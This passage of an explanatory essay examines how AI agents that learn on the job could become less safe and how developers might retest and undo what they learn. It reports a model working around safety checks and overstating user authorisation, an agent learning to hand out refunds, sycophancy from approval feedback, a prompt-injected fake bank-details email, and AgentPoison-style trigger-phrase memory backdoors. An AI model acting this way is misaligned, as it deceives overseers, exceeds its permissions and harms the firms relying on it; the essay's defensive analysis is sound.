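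Daniel Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* writer who gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, expects a different order of events. He thought AI would program better than any human by about early 2028, which would speed up research on algorithms. AI would then automate the research completely, speeding up progress again. An advance that seems likely to take until 2032 at today's pace might then come later in 2028. In *AI 2027*, learning on the job develops gradually. Developers retrain their model weekly, then daily, using more and more data from its work, until they find a more elegant method.

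Patel and Kokotajlo therefore disagree about whether AI can automate AI research before it can learn on the job. If research judgement comes only from long experience, the inability to learn on the job would also hold back the AIs meant to solve that problem. METR's findings partly support both views. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic without learning as a person does, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR's doubts about full automation concern the work where feedback is rare and judgement matters most.

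Patel also expected plenty of warning. AI companies want to release new abilities quickly, so he thought the public would see a poor early version of continual learning well before one that works like a human's. This is more reassuring about pooled learning in products than about AI research, because a company can use a model internally before anyone outside knows about it.

### Safety tests that go out of date

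At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that continual learning could invalidate earlier safety tests. As Transformer reports, she said that machine-learning students learn to keep training and testing strictly apart. A model that trains while people use it breaks this rule, because its developer has tested only an earlier version.

The developer tests an agent with weights θ₀ and memory s₀, which is usually empty, but after n updates customers are using an agent with weights θₙ and memory sₙ. Today the weights normally stay at θ₀, which gives some protection. Transformer argues that if a model changed with every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget some of its original training.

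Small risks add up when updates are frequent. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce about 1,750 versions of its model in a year if it never stopped. If each update had a one in a thousand chance of weakening a safeguard without anybody noticing, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be 83% (1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰). Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline, because a drop of a tenth of a percentage point may be too small to detect, even though a hundred such drops add up to ten points.

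An agent can also change for the worse while its weights stay fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents, including those built on leading models, can become less safe when they revise their memory, tools or working procedures, as well as when they retrain their weights. In one example, a customer-service agent's records associate refunds with good ratings, so it starts to offer refunds too freely. The agent has drawn a reasonable conclusion from feedback that left out what the refunds cost, without anyone attacking it or telling it to do anything wrong. Froger and colleagues' agents picked up a bad habit in a similar way when they kept returning to the leaked solutions.

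Learning could make rare misconduct more common. When Anthropic monitored use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found a few cases in which the model worked around a safety check or a broken permission system to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. That rate should stay about the same in a model with fixed weights and no memory of the episode. But if an agent learns from whether its manager accepts the finished work, each successful workaround would teach it to do the same again, because it looks to the manager like any other success.

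### Planted memories and learning to please

An attacker can also teach an agent something false. Suppose the invoice agent receives an email, apparently from Hartley Ceramics, with an instruction to save the supplier's new bank details for all future payments. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads as part of its work. Without a memory, the agent might send one payment to the wrong account. If it saves the details, it may send every later payment for Hartley there too, long after the email has left its context. If the firm's agents share a memory, they may all do the same.

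*AgentPoison* (2024) demonstrated a more deliberate version, in which the attacker inserts a few false examples into the store of past cases that an agent searches. The agent behaves normally until a request contains a phrase the attacker has chosen. The search then returns the false examples, which lead the agent to take a harmful action. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this, because the testers don't know the phrase.

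Newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on one outside test of prompt injection. But an agent that learns on the job can't ignore everything it reads in an email, because real suppliers do change their bank details. It has to judge whom to believe, as a human clerk does when she phones the supplier on the number already on file.

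The person giving feedback can also unintentionally teach an agent to flatter them, because an agent trained on approval learns to do whatever earns it. Usually that is good work, but sometimes it is telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company had started using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and believed this had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Patel's sketch of how models would learn at the end of 2027 also relies on a thumbs up or down, given after a week of work.

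OpenAI could see the flattery because millions of people were using the same model. If each manager had an agent trained on her own reactions, nobody else might notice when one of those agents stopped reporting bad news. Lambert compares continual learning to social media algorithms, which already adapt to each user. He writes that he would be happy to have continual learning if companies had better incentives, but that on the current path he would rather they didn't offer it to the public at all.

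### Why better learning could also make AI safer

The same ability could help people keep an agent under control. To stop its models from presenting guesses as facts, Anthropic has to train the next version differently and hope that the change works everywhere. If an agent learned as well as a good employee, a supervisor could explain the problem once and expect the agent to stop. She could also correct a harmful habit when it first appeared instead of months later.

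But an agent that accepts every correction is only as safe as the people correcting it. It would accept the false bank details as readily as the rule about consignment goods. A safer agent would learn easily from people with authority over the matter and resist corrections from everyone else, which is harder to achieve than learning from everybody or from nobody.

Slow progress on learning may also be useful for safety. If Patel is right that AI can't do whole jobs without learning on the job, the delay gives companies and governments more time to prepare. But his forecasts covered a wide range of dates, and he wrote in 2025 that it still made sense to prepare for a superintelligence with harmful goals in 2028.

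The risk also depends on how an agent learns, because people can read lessons stored in its notes but not those stored in its weights. Greenblatt thinks better learning may develop from in-context learning, possibly using "neuralese", in which a model passes along its intermediate thoughts as strings of numbers instead of words. He warns that this would greatly increase the risk of AI with harmful goals, presumably because people could no longer check its reasoning by reading it. Written notes are therefore attractive for safety, even where training would teach the agent more.

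### Retesting and undoing what an agent has learned

Developers can retest a model after it changes, and Anthropic's 2025 policy required some of this. When customers fine-tuned a model, Anthropic filtered their training data for harmful material and automatically tested whether the model still behaved harmlessly. The company also had to consider a full new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under the current policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis if a new model poses significantly greater risks.

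These intervals suit a company that releases a new model every few months, but they would be too long for a model that changed every few hours. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, during which a model on Cursor's schedule would have changed about 60 times. Automatic tests could run on every version, ideally comparing it with both the original and the previous version. Human experts work more slowly, so they would have to focus on the learning process itself. For example, they could spend two weeks trying to teach an agent to hide bad news or to trust a fake supplier, and measure how often they succeeded.

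For each customer's agent, the harness could make memory reversible by recording where every note came from and keeping earlier versions. If the email from Hartley Ceramics turned out to be fraudulent, the firm could delete the note with the bank details and any other notes the agent had based on it. The firm would then have to look for payments made in the meantime, since restoring the memory wouldn't reverse them.

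Lessons in the weights are harder to undo. The developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but doing so also removes everything useful the model has learned since. An adapter trained for a single customer is easier to undo, because the developer can switch it off without affecting anyone else. If the developer has kept the training data, it could also remove the bad examples and retrain the adapter.

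Anthropic currently plans to keep comprehensive logs of its own AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour and for training data that conflicts with the values it wants its models to have. A company whose models learned from customers would need similar checks on what the models were learning, but customers might not want the company to inspect it.

A firm can also control which lessons agents save and when those lessons spread. The invoice agent might be free to save a note about a report's format but need the accountant's approval to save anything that affects payments. A new lesson could stay with one agent for a month before the others received it, so that a mistake would harm one set of accounts instead of all of them. This delay would slow the pooled learning that Patel expects to be valuable, and a firm would be under pressure to skip the delay if its competitors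 did.
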